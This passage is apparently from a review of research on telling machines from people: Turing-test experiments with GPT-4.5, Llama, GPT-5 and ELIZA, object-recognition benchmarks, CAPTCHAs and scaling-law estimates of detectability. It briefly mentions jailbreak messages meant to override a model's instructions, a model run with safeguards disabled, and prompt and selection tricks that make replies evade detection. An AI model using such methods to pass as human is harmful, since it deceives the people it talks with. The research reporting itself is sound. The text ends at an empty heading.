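Most judges asked little that would be difficult for a language model. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk, for instance about the player's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19 per cent they asked directly whether the player was human. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, such as the sums and chess problems in Turing's examples. A game could include several kinds of question.

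Judges were most accurate when they said something strange, such as typing random letters, or when they tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, typically by telling it to ignore them. Few judges did either, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these tactics helped or whether shrewder judges happened to use them. Weintraub, who won the first Loebner contest, had also suggested typing gibberish to expose his own program.

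Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful for identifying the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because models have learnt from a lot of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. French had expected a machine's lack of human experience to expose it, but he proposed much less direct questions.

When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited the player's writing style (27 per cent) or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Many cited only a feeling. Their verdicts tended to be most accurate when they cited how directly a player handled questions, or that a player didn't know something. One judge chose a player because making an error made that player seem more human.

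Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought a modern AI would not be so rude or sarcastic. This accounts for part of its 23 per cent, although some judges may just have been careless.

The undergraduates were better judges than the Prolific participants. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they also did better with every other kind of question except one. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on knowledge they shared with the human player, such as current slang or where to have lunch on campus. Even so, they judged GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than their fellow student, to be the human in 69 per cent of games.

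### Fifteen-minute games

Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with games that lasted exactly fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. A new group of 205 Prolific participants played 396 games. The median conversation had 22 messages, or about 11 from the judge to each player.

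GPT-5 won 89 of its 150 games (59.3 per cent), Llama won 84 of 151 (55.6 per cent), and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (16.8 per cent). Both language models therefore passed again. GPT-5's lead over the human players was only marginally significant, so it is weaker evidence than GPT-4.5's lead that a machine can seem more human than people do.

Llama and ELIZA both did better with Prolific participants in five-minute games than in fifteen-minute ones, winning 65 and 27 per cent of the shorter games. Extra time may have helped the judges, though chance could explain either drop. Within the fifteen-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. But Jones and Bergen tested the longer format only on Prolific participants, who had been easier to fool than the undergraduates. Llama won fewer than half of its five-minute games against the undergraduates, and might well have done worse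 against them over fifteen minutes.

### How much a pass proves

The rule that a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent leaves room for a real difference, as Llama's 49 wins in 108 games against undergraduates illustrate:

win rate = 49 / 108 ≈ 0.454

standard error = √(0.454 × 0.546 / 108) ≈ 0.048

95% interval = 0.454 ± 1.96 × 0.048 ≈ 0.36 to 0.55

The interval is the range of true win rates that are reasonably plausible given the games. It includes 50 per cent, so Llama passed. If the judges had been guessing, Llama would have won 49 games or fewer about one time in five. But the interval also includes 36 per cent, which would mean undergraduates can pick out the human nearly two times in three.

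More games would narrow the interval. If Llama's true win rate were 45 per cent, researchers would need about 600 games for an 80 per cent chance of showing that it was below 50 per cent.

This rule favours small experiments. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt won 32 of its 76 games against Prolific participants, or 42 per cent, which is not significantly below 50 per cent, so it technically passed in that group. If it had won at the same rate over 147 games, the number it played there with the persona prompt, it would have failed.

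ELIZA's low win rate shows that the judges were paying enough attention to notice an obvious machine, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed a small difference between Llama and a person.

A better rule would set the lowest acceptable win rate in advance and require the whole interval to lie above it. If that limit were 40 per cent, for example, Llama would fail among the undergraduates. It would pass if the undergraduates and the Prolific participants were combined, because the interval for its 139 wins in 247 games starts at about 50 per cent. But the combined win rate of 56 per cent describes neither group well, since the two groups' win rates differed by more than chance would easily explain.

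The evidence that GPT-4.5 with the persona passed does not depend on a null result. For the two groups together, the confidence interval for how often judges took it for the human runs from about 67 to 78 per cent, well above any reasonable threshold for passing. Each judge played it at most once, so a few gullible judges could not have produced the result through repeated games.

### Finnish and personal versions

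*Cultural Competence in Context* tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, which the researchers expected to be harder for a language model than English. Models learn from much less Finnish text, and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the formal written language. The researchers predicted in advance that judges would identify the model more often than chance. In 36 games in May 2026, judges gave 17 correct verdicts, 16 incorrect ones and 3 undecided, so the model passed by the paper's criterion. The experiment was small and included no weak program like ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention.

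The judges' reasons are more informative. They assessed the players after every question, 178 times in all. When they relied on language, they were wrong more often than right, because they assumed that colloquial Finnish must come from a person. For example, one judge asked both players what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. One recommended exercising earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18, and the other advised worrying less about what people think. The judge took the second answer's casual language and missing comma as signs of a human. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for a personal history with memories and tastes, or tested known weaknesses of language models.

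The Finnish researchers also had the model write its own persona prompt. They gave it the game description that the human players received and asked for instructions that would make a model convincing. They added only that each answer should be about as long as the human player's. Bergen had suspected that models are worse at working out how to seem human than at following directions. Here the model wrote the directions and still passed, though matching the length of the human's answers removed one way to tell the model from the human.

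For their Personal Imitation Game, Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages. They tested it on 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. In one version, the judge had to choose between the system and a friend who was also imitating the author, and picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. In the other, the judge had to choose between the system and the real author, and picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that second result runs from about 43 to 82 per cent.

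The rules made the system's task easier by requiring players to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. Wellyanto and colleagues wanted to stop judges from asking questions like what they had given the author for a birthday, which would have made the game trivial for friends. But a suspicious friend would ask such questions, so the result is better evidence of whether the system could copy the author's manner than of whether it could replace the author in a friendship. Wellyanto and colleagues mention another project, also based on ten years of one person's messages, in which imitations were much better at fooling strangers than acquaintances.

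### Speech and group chats

Machines were much easier to detect by voice. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine systems that answer speech with speech, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They recorded 28 people from ten countries and regions talking to these systems, usually for 20 to 60 seconds, and collected recordings of people talking to each other. Visitors to a website then listened and said whether the second speaker was human or machine.

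The listeners took the systems for human in 7 to 31 per cent of cases, depending on the system, and took real people for human in 87 per cent of cases in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. Li and colleagues had removed conversations in which a system revealed that it was a machine, and many human conversations in which people interrupted each other. Both choices helped the systems, which makes their failure clearer. However, the listeners could not ask questions themselves, and the systems date from 2025.

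Raters gave the systems nearly human scores for logical coherence and for remembering earlier parts of the conversation, but lower scores for rhythm, stress and emotion. The systems also seldom said "um" or took an audible breath. Li and colleagues also had speech software read out scripted conversations, some of them adapted from real human dialogue. Listeners judged these to be human more often than they did most of the nine systems, but less often than recordings of people. So the sound of the voice was only part of the problem. Turing had kept voices out of his game for reasons of this kind, and these results don't contradict a pass in text.

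Di Maio and colleagues tried a group version of the Turing test with 17 people and 19 language models. Players joined rooms of four for three minutes without knowing how many of the others were human, and then everyone, including the models, guessed who the humans were. People sometimes mistook the models for humans, but 17 people are too few to show how often this would happen in general.

### Expert judges and longer questioning

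Some critics deny that these experiments ran the test Turing intended. One earlier paper claimed that nobody had yet run even a minimally serious version of the test, and that ChatGPT-4 fails it. *ChatGPT-4 and other LLMs in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2025) disputes both claims.

Turing compared the machine's success with a man's success at imitating a woman, whereas Jones and Bergen ran no such games and used 50 per cent as the standard. This didn't necessarily make the test easier for the machines, because Turing's standard would have been lower than 50 per cent if men fooled judges in fewer than half of their games. Jones and Bergen also mention a version in which the human player has to pretend to be a woman as well, which they think would be harder for the judge because both players would be lying.

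In the earlier test that followed Turing closely, nearly everyone could identify the machine. But that test used an older, weaker model and had no time limit, so it's unclear whether the procedure, the extra time or the model explains the result. Finding out would require repeating the test with a current model and a good persona prompt.

The judges are a more serious limitation. Jones and Bergen suggest that future experiments try experts in AI or psychology, rewards for correct verdicts, practice with feedback, and games of an hour or more. They paid their Prolific participants for taking part but not for correct verdicts. Wellyanto and colleagues did pay for success in their all-human baseline games, where the judge and the real target each received $5 if the judge guessed correctly and the impersonator received $10 if the judge guessed wrong. A text-based Turing test could use the same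 scheme.

It isn't obvious that experts would do better. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who said they knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently more accurate. In Li and colleagues' speech test, however, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the least familiar. Frequent chatbot users also haven't necessarily studied how chatbots fail. An expert who knew that strange messages and jailbreaks had been associated with accurate verdicts could use them in every game, though the machine's developers could train it to resist them.

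Long games are also largely untested. The Finnish games took between 30 and 100 minutes, longer than Jones and Bergen's, but each judge also answered another judge's questions and typically asked only about five. The two-hour interviews in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet would allow far more questions. At the pace of the fifteen-minute games, a judge could send each player 88 messages in two hours.

This could make a large difference even if the machine hardly ever slips. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each message has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the machine beyond doubt, and that judges who see no such slip can only guess:

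| Length of game | Messages to each player | Chance of exposure | Machine's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 | 4% | 48% |
| 15 minutes | 11 | 10% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 88 | 59% | 21% |

The machine would probably pass the first two tests, because it takes several hundred games to distinguish 45 per cent from 50. In the two-hour test it would do about as badly as ELIZA. A real machine might do better, because tired judges may overlook its mistakes, or worse, because judges can return to an answer that seemed odd.

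## How machines compare with people at identifying objects

A machine could match people at identifying objects by being right as often as they are or by giving the answers they would give, and it could do either without the other. One of Microsoft's programs labelled a photograph of a train "railroad", "outdoor" and "sky". All three labels may be correct, but most people would mention the train. A machine that mistakes a half-hidden dog for a wolf is wrong, but if most people make the same mistake, it has answered as a person would.

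### Objects at odd angles

By 2019, image classifiers could beat the average person on ImageNet, but most ImageNet photographs show an object from a familiar side and in its usual place. If kettles usually appear on stoves, a classifier may learn to recognise the stove as much as the kettle. Researchers at MIT and IBM built a collection called ObjectNet to remove such clues. Axios' *An obstacle course to make AI better* reports that crowdsourced workers took 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of household object, from 50 angles and against varying backgrounds. The workers followed instructions about how to turn the object, where to hold the camera and which room to use, so a kettle might be in the bathroom, or a chair upside down on the floor.

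The performance of leading systems dropped by 40 to 45 per cent. Axios doesn't say whether this means percentage points or a share of the earlier score. A classifier that had scored 90 per cent on ImageNet would score 45 to 50 per cent in the first case and 50 to 54 per cent in the second, so it would fail on about half of the objects either way.

This result no longer holds for the best systems. CoCa, a model that Google researchers described in 2022, identified about 83 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures whose objects are also on ImageNet's list. It scored about 86 per cent on ImageNet itself, so unusual views lowered its score by only a few points.

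Machines have also caught up with people on pictures altered in other ways, such as by blurring or added noise. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that the best models beat people on most of the sets of altered pictures it tested. But the people saw each picture only briefly, and might have done better with time to look again.

### Young children

Brooks set the goal of matching a two-year-old's object recognition, but two-year-olds are hard to test, so the closest comparisons use slightly older children. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, showed distorted photographs to 146 children aged 4 to 15. Even the four- to six-year-olds outperformed networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures. The children relied mainly on an object's shape, as adults do, while the networks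 relied more on texture. By then, networks trained on much larger collections had matched adults on such pictures, so the children's advantage was that they had learned from less visual input.

*Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (Ayzenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that three-year-olds could identify objects from sparse or disrupted pictures shown for only a tenth of a second. Computer models matched the children only if trained on more examples than a child could have experienced.

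The two studies suggest that machines learn less efficiently than small children, which matters to anyone who, like Brooks, wants a machine to recognise giraffes after seeing one drawing. Neither study shows that today's machines recognise objects less well than small children do.

Most leading models did worse than an average three-year-old on tests from BabyVision, a collection released in January 2026. The best model at the time answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 94 per cent for adults. But these tests of basic vision don't require a machine to name objects, and models released since January may do much better.

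### Naming without a list

In ObjectNet and ImageNet, a classifier chooses from fixed labels. Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, instead asked 13 models "What type of object is in this image?" and let them answer freely. The models process both pictures and text. Free answers are harder to mark, because a model may use a different word from the official label or bury the right word in a long sentence. The researchers therefore marked each answer in four ways:

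- Text inclusion checks whether the answer contains the official label, letter for letter. It rejects "sofa" if the label is "couch", and accepts "trash can" if the label is "can".
- Llama inclusion asks a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, whether the answer fits the label, and counts only a yes or a no.
- Semantic similarity converts the whole answer and the label into strings of numbers and measures how close they are, from 0 to 1.
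- Concept similarity does the same for each part of the answer and keeps the highest value, so "a photo of an elephant in the room" loses nothing for the extra words.

The table gives the highest score among the 13 models on the first two measures. The last column is for SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with labels and was given the full list of possible answers.

| What the pictures show | Answer contains the label | Llama accepts the answer | SigLIP, with the list |
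|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and places | 46% | 79% | 82% |
| Textures, actions and satellite views | 11% | 47% | 62% |
| Flowers, foods and pets | 36% | 64% | 93% |
| Models of car and aircraft | 13% | 77% | 69% |

On everyday objects and places, the best free answers were nearly as good as SigLIP's choices from the list. They were much worse on flowers, foods and pets, where the list helps most because it limits the breeds or dishes SigLIP can choose from. The low scores in the second row may partly reflect the question, which asked for a type of object even though the expected answers were words like "striped".

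In the last row, Llama accepted 77 per cent of the answers that one version of LLaVA-OneVision gave about cars and aircraft. This was the highest share for any model, but it isn't a success for free naming, because practically none of those answers contained the official label and their concept similarity was the lowest of all 13 models. Answers such as "car" would produce this pattern. "Car" is true but far too general, since the official label gives the make, model and year.

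Conti and colleagues use such disagreements between measures to sort the errors. If Llama accepts an answer with low concept similarity, the answer is probably correct but too generic. If Llama rejects an answer with high concept similarity, the model being tested has probably confused two similar things and given a specific but wrong answer. For a picture of a caprese salad, Llama accepted "food" and rejected "creamy sauce", even though "creamy sauce" was closer to the label. The sorting relies on Llama's judgments, which can be wrong. Llama also rejected "handheld device" for a cellphone, although that is no vaguer than "food" for a salad. Some other answers that look like errors correctly name something else in the picture, such as the bed when the label was "bedroom".

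The researchers reduced the generic answers by changing the question, and reduced the specific mistakes by having models reason before answering. The first result suggests that a model that answers "car" could sometimes have given a more specific answer. How much a generic answer should count against a machine depends on the standard. A child who calls an Airbus a plane has identified it well enough for everyday purposes, and most adults couldn't name the aircraft model either. The tests on cars and aircraft require more expertise than Brooks expects of a two-year-old.

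Models score very low when only exact names count as correct. In *Fine-R1* (2026), seven small open models gave the exact name of a bird, dog, flower, pet, car or aircraft in 8 to 14 per cent of cases on average. The results were also uneven. Idefics2-8B gave the exact name for 54 per cent of the pictures in one group of flowers and 0.4 per cent in another, which seems more like a gap in vocabulary than a general inability to see flowers.

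Bad labels also lower the scores. When Kisel and colleagues marked free answers against their corrected labels instead of ImageNet's originals, Qwen3-VL's score rose from 69 to 77 per cent and InternVL3.5's from 59 to 68 per cent. Part of this increase probably arose because some pictures now have several right answers. The researchers conclude that much of these models' reported weakness comes from poor labels and flawed marking. In a small study of difficult pictures, human annotators confirmed or used the models' suggestions about half the time, so the models sometimes helped to correct the labels.

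Example pictures can help a model name things without a list of possible names, but Garosi, Farina and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers* that models struggled when the information accompanying the pictures was imperfect. Having the model guess a label for each example picture, then revise each guess in light of the others, improved this kind of naming without further training.

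All 13 models Conti tested have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, at most about a fiftieth as many as the Llama model that passed the three-party Turing test. Their scores are therefore poor evidence of what the largest models can do.

### Answering as people do

*Partial success* also asked whether people and machines get the same pictures wrong. Suppose a person and a machine each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on about 64 pictures and both wrong on about 4, and so would agree on 68. If they actually agree on 76, a common measure of consistency is

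(0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means that they always succeed and fail together. *Partial success* found that people's errors still differed substantially from machines', while most models tended to make the same errors as one another, even when their designers had trained them quite differently. A machine can therefore be as accurate as a person and still give itself away by its mistakes.

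*Turing-like tests for language and vision* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 26 October 2026) is the largest study of whether judges notice such differences. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems in six tasks. In 72,191 trials, 1,916 human judges and 10 automatic ones decided whether answers came from a person or a machine. In most tasks, the judge saw a single answer, with an even chance that it came from a person. The researchers call the tests "Turing-like" because judges could not ask questions.

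They summarise each task by its imitation detectability, the average of the judges' accuracy on human answers and on machine answers. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect detection. For naming objects, it is

(0.53 + 0.63) / 2 = 0.58

because the judges recognised 53 per cent of the human answers and 63 per cent of the machine answers.

| Task | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised | Imitation detectability | Automatic judges (human, machine) |
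|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture in a sentence | 67% | 46% | 0.57 | 72%, 83% |
| Giving a word associated with another | 58% | 47% | 0.53 | 97%, 91% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 | 65%, 67% |
| Naming a picture's main colour | 55% | 61% | 0.58 | Worse than people |
| Naming three things in a picture | 53% | 63% | 0.58 | 90%, 72% |
| Moving the eyes over a picture | 63% | 50% | 0.57 | 79%, 80% |

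These figures come from the September 2025 preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues. They match the figures from the published article that Antipov (2026) reports in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*.

A value near 0.5 may mean that the machine imitates people well, or only that the judges can't do the task. In the eye-movement task, judges watched yellow circles move over a picture and decided whether they traced a person's gaze or a program's prediction. When the researchers laid eye movements recorded for one picture over a different picture, the judges did no better than chance. They noticed only obvious faults, such as a gaze that never left one spot. Their 50 per cent accuracy on the machines' eye movements is therefore weak evidence that those movements resembled people's.

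### Three words for a picture

In the object task, people and machines labelled 808 everyday photographs. The people answered "What do you see in this image?" with any three single words. The machines were commercial image-labelling services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and Detectron2, an open-source program from Facebook that draws boxes around objects and labels them. For a photograph of a train, one person wrote "track, train, tree", while Google's service returned "train, sky, vehicle" and Amazon's returned "train, transportation, vehicle". People seldom say that they see "transportation", though the machines' words are not wrong.

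Detectron fooled the judges 49 per cent of the time, and Google's service came second with 35 per cent. The judges accepted only 53 per cent of the real human answers as human, so Detectron was almost as convincing as a person. Zhang and colleagues say this is because Detectron tends to pick the same three prominent objects that people pick.

But Detectron can only choose from a fixed list of common objects, and it had trained on pictures from the same collection as the test photographs. The list may even have made its answers seem more human, because it contains plain words such as "train" and "dog", so Detectron can't answer "transportation". It would have no suitable word for a samovar, so if the test had used unfamiliar objects, its answers would probably have shown that it was a machine.

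The researchers also trained a simple program to judge whether answers came from people or machines, using numbers that represent the three words. Without seeing the photographs, it correctly identified 90 per cent of the human answers and 72 per cent of the machine answers, including 93 per cent of those from Microsoft's service. The machines' choice of words therefore differed clearly from people's, but the human judges missed most of the difference.

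The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the automatic judge had trained on many labelled answers, whereas the human judges had seen none. When Zhang and colleagues gave people some practice with feedback and retrained the automatic judge on equally few examples, it still outperformed them in the object task. Practice did not significantly improve the human judges. Experience may matter more than practice, since 33 experts in AI were better than other people at recognising machine answers, though not human ones. ChatGPT also outperformed the human judges in all three vision tasks without any training examples.

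These object results are older than their publication date suggests. Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) released a first version of the study in November 2022, after accessing the three commercial services that October. The services were designed to label pictures usefully, and nobody had instructed them to answer like a person.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was the newest system in the vision tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave it nearly the same question as the people and asked for three different one-word answers. Its imitation detectability for objects was 0.44, which means that judges were wrong more often than right. If they again accepted 53 per cent of the human answers, they must have taken GPT-4o's answers for human about 65 per cent of the time:

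2 × 0.44 − 0.53 = 0.35

where 0.35 is the share of its answers that they recognised as a machine's. GPT-4o stayed between 0.44 and 0.56 in all six tasks. Unlike Detectron, it has no fixed list, so it is better evidence that a general system can name objects in a humanlike way. It is still evidence about three words at a time, which leave a judge little to go on.

In picture descriptions too, a more accurate program could be less humanlike. A program called GIT matched human-written captions more closely than BLIP did by the usual scores, but BLIP was better at fooling judges. Detectron, however, did well at both detecting objects and sounding human.

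### Watching a conversation and taking part in one

Results on the conversation task depend heavily on who chooses the questions. Judges read finished conversations of up to 24 messages in which neither speaker was trying to expose the other. They took the speakers for human 64 per cent of the time when both were people and 57 per cent when both were machines. Antipov reports that the difference was not significant. The machines had some help, because the researchers had regenerated some conversations in which GPT-3 repeated itself or stopped early but had not filtered the human ones.

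BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, did best. Human judges took it for a person 67 per cent of the time when it talked to another copy of itself, but only 49 per cent when it talked to a person. The automatic judge, which looked at one sentence at a time, detected BlenderBot more easily than any other machine. The human judges may have followed the sense of the conversation and missed peculiarities in BlenderBot's sentences.

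The researchers also ran a live test in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo through a mobile app. The judges correctly told the two apart in all ten conversations, after an average of only 2.5 rounds of messages. Guessing would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing this result. But in three of the ten, the person pretended to be a machine while the model tried to show that it was one, so only seven tested whether the model could pass as human.

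Judges could recognize GPT-3.5 partly by its manner. When one judge asked both players whether they were familiar with AI, the model's reply was that it was, including "its applications in neuroscience", while the person wrote "I think so ;)". Typing speed and reply length were further clues, and a model's safety training could make it reveal that it was an AI.

The researchers then switched to Llama 3 70B with its safeguards disabled. In 188 new trials with 28 participants, the judges made some mistakes, though they did better as conversations grew longer. This agrees with the five-minute results, in which judges also questioned the players themselves and newer models passed. The perfect score therefore seems to reflect a particular model and its prompt more than any lasting advantage of live questioning.

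### Picture puzzles as proof of being human

Websites have used the gap between human and machine vision as a practical test for years. Agrawal recounts in *Guilty until proven human* that bots in 2000 were creating millions of fake accounts to send spam. A team at Carnegie Mellon, including Luis von Ahn and Manuel Blum, responded with the CAPTCHA, which asked visitors to type distorted text. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The test reverses Turing's arrangement by making a machine the judge.

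Later versions asked people to click on every square of a photograph that contained an object such as a bus or a traffic light. Machines eventually learnt to solve both kinds. Many sites now rely more on other signals, such as mouse movements and browser data about earlier visits.

A CAPTCHA of this sort checks only whether the answer is right, so it stops working once machines are right often enough. A site could instead check whether the answer sounds human, as the automatic judge did in the object task. With that judge's accuracy, it would let in 28 per cent of the machines and turn away 10 per cent of the people. This check would probably do worse against a machine that had learnt to say "train" instead of "transportation".

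## Whether larger language models are harder to tell from people

Larger language models predict text better, which should make their writing harder to detect, since a perfect predictor's writing would be indistinguishable from a person's. But prediction improves slowly with size, and the chatbots that judges talk to are no longer pure text predictors.

### From prediction error to evidence

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, worked out how much text a judge would need to detect a model with a given prediction error. They developed this method, the Direct Approach, at the research institute Epoch to estimate an upper limit on the computation needed to automate work such as science. They assumed that a model must be at least as competent as a scientist if experts can't tell its output from a scientist's. The computation needed could be less than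 this limit, because a machine can be very good at something, such as the game of Go, without doing it as people do.

An ideal judge would read a text one token at a time, knowing how likely a person and the model each are to write any given token next. Suppose that after "I left my umbrella on the", people write "bus" 30 per cent of the time and the model 20 per cent. If the next token is "bus", it favours a human author by 30 to 20, or 1.5 to 1. If the token after that favours a human by 2 to 1, the combined odds are 3 to 1.

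It is easier to add the logarithms of these ratios than to multiply the ratios themselves. A model's loss on human text is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. No predictor can do better than the true human probabilities p, so the lowest possible loss is the average of −ln p. Subtracting one from the other gives

average of ln(p / q) = L − E

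where L is the model's loss and E is the floor. The left side is the evidence that an ideal judge gains from an average token of human text, and the right side is the reducible loss. A judge who starts with even odds and wants to reach odds of R to 1 therefore needs about

ln R / (L − E)

tokens. Many single tokens point the wrong way, so the odds wander up and down before they reach R. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, shows that the same formula roughly holds when the model wrote the text, provided the model is already close to human. Halving the reducible loss then doubles the time a model can survive in a Turing test.

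### What ten thousand times the computation would buy

Barnett and Besiroglu took the reducible loss from a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022. It has separate terms for a model's parameters, N, and its training tokens, D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

DeepMind's own model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

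reducible loss ≈ 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25

tokens for odds of 9 to 1 ≈ ln 9 / 0.25 ≈ 9

so an ideal judge would be 90 per cent sure after less than a sentence. Training takes computation roughly in proportion to N × D, so a hundred times the parameters and a hundred times the data would take 10,000 times the computation. The result would be

reducible loss ≈ 0.017 + 0.045 ≈ 0.062

tokens for odds of 9 to 1 ≈ ln 9 / 0.062 ≈ 35

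or about two sentences.

These constants are uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the dots' positions and colours in a published chart, and fitted the same kind of formula to them. They found that the published exponent of 0.28 had been rounded from 0.2849, which was enough to spoil the predictions. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had also stopped too early. With the new constants, the ideal judge needs about 14 tokens for the Chinchilla-sized model and 72 for the larger one. Scale helps somewhat more on this estimate, but the judge can still identify the larger model within a few sentences.

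Both estimates extrapolate beyond the models used to fit the formula. Most of those models had far fewer than 70 billion parameters, and none trained on more than about 500 billion tokens. In *Skaling* (2026), a revised version of the Chinchilla formula usually had smaller errors than the original outside the range of the fitted models.

An error in the floor could matter more. The formula's E is the lowest loss this type of model can reach, and human writing may be more predictable than E implies. If the true floor were 0.1 lower, an ideal judge would detect even an infinitely large model after about 22 tokens. The floor isn't known to within 0.1, since the two fits estimate it at 1.69 and 1.82.

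### Why real judges need more text

People can't calculate these probabilities, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge gains less evidence from each token than an ideal judge would. They divide the ideal judge's evidence per token by a "slowdown factor". A human judge with a factor of 10 needs ten times as much text as an ideal judge.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes its factor from an internal poll, because there were no reliable data. The median was about 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of 290. With DeepMind's published constants, these values give the following numbers of tokens for odds of 9 to 1:

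| Model | Ideal judge | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 53 | Slowdown of 290 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's size | 9 | 90 | 470 | 2,600 |
| 100 times the parameters and data | 35 | 350 | 1,900 | 10,000 |

A player in the five-minute Turing tests typically wrote about four messages. If each had 15 tokens, the judge saw 60 tokens, too few for 90 per cent confidence about either model even with a slowdown of 10. So a model can pass a short test even though an ideal judge would recognise it almost at once. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tried different slowdown factors in Epoch's model and found the predicted dates fairly sensitive to them.

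Liu roughly estimated the factor from the online game Human or Not. He reckoned that players saw 30 to 50 tokens from their partner and were right 60 to 70 per cent of the time, which implies a gain of 0.01 to 0.03 units of evidence per token. By his calculation, an ideal judge would gain about 0.14 per token from GPT-4, so the players were 5 to 14 times slower. But the game used several models besides GPT-4, and its bots were playing characters instead of simply predicting text. *Human or Not?* (2023), the paper about the game, reports that players were right more often with human partners (73 per cent) than with bots (60 per cent).

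Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a better experiment, in which volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 per cent sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would earn more for stopping early and for being right as often as they claimed. Liu thinks the ideal judge's score would be hard to calculate for comparison, because nobody knows the probability that a person would write a phrase that has never appeared before. He suggests having people distinguish two language models instead, since the probabilities for both would be available.

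A single slowdown factor may also misdescribe how people judge, because it implies that they interpret every clue correctly but learn too little from it. But the judges in the Finnish test took casual language as a sign of a person when it often came from the model, and more text doesn't help a judge who mistakes signs of a model for signs of a person. On the other hand, a judge in a Turing test can ask questions, while the ideal judge only reads the text it is given. One well-chosen question may provide more evidence than several pages of ordinary text.

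### How post-training makes a model easier to detect

The Direct Approach describes a model that reproduces the probabilities in its training text. Post-training deliberately changes those probabilities, because developers want an assistant to give polite and complete answers, which people often don't. Suppose people answer "How was your day?" with "fine" 10 per cent of the time, and an assistant does so 0.1 per cent of the time. A person is then 100 times as likely as the assistant to give that answer, so a player who types "fine" has given strong evidence of being human. An assistant can therefore know more than a smaller text predictor and still be easier to tell from a person.

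A prompt can reverse some of this. In the five-minute tests, adding the persona to GPT-4.5's prompt raised its win rate by more than the gap between its win rate and GPT-4o's with the plain prompt.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues compared models with and without post-training in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025). They had nine open models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, each in the style of a particular user. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and machine replies. When the prompt included a description of the user, the classifier classified at least 85 per cent of replies correctly for every model.

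The hardest models to detect were base models, which have been through the first large training run but not post-training. Pagan and colleagues suggest that post-training makes text more machine-like by introducing regular habits of style. Their results from further training on users' own writing fit this explanation. This training tended to help post-trained assistants avoid detection more than it helped base models, some of which became easier to detect.

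Pagan and colleagues conclude that scaling up does not make a model's writing more human, but only one of the nine models they tested was large. That model, Llama 3.1 70B, is a base model with 70 billion parameters. It did no better than models with 4 to 8 billion, and sometimes did worse.

One large model is limited evidence for that conclusion, particularly since theory suggests that both sizes should be easy to detect in this test. Suppose that Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters were both trained on 15 trillion tokens. DeepMind's published formula gives them reducible losses of about 0.26 and 0.17. After reading a 20-token reply, an ideal judge would on average have odds of about 175 to 1 that the smaller model's reply came from a machine, and 30 to 1 for the larger model's. The larger model would be harder to detect, but a good classifier would still detect it nearly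 every time. The result does show that a ninefold increase in size did not make the model noticeably harder for a real classifier to detect.

Changing the prompt did more than increasing model size to make replies harder to tell from a person's. Adding descriptions of the user made little difference or made the replies slightly easier to detect. Adding ten examples of the user's earlier replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 per cent, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10 per cent. The researchers also had each model write 20 replies and used a second classifier to pick the one that seemed most human, which usually lowered accuracy by a further 5 to 10 points.

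Even after these improvements, the original classifier was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Replies that sounded more human were harder to detect, but they tended to be less similar in meaning to what the user had actually said.

### People and models judging GPT-4 and GPT-5

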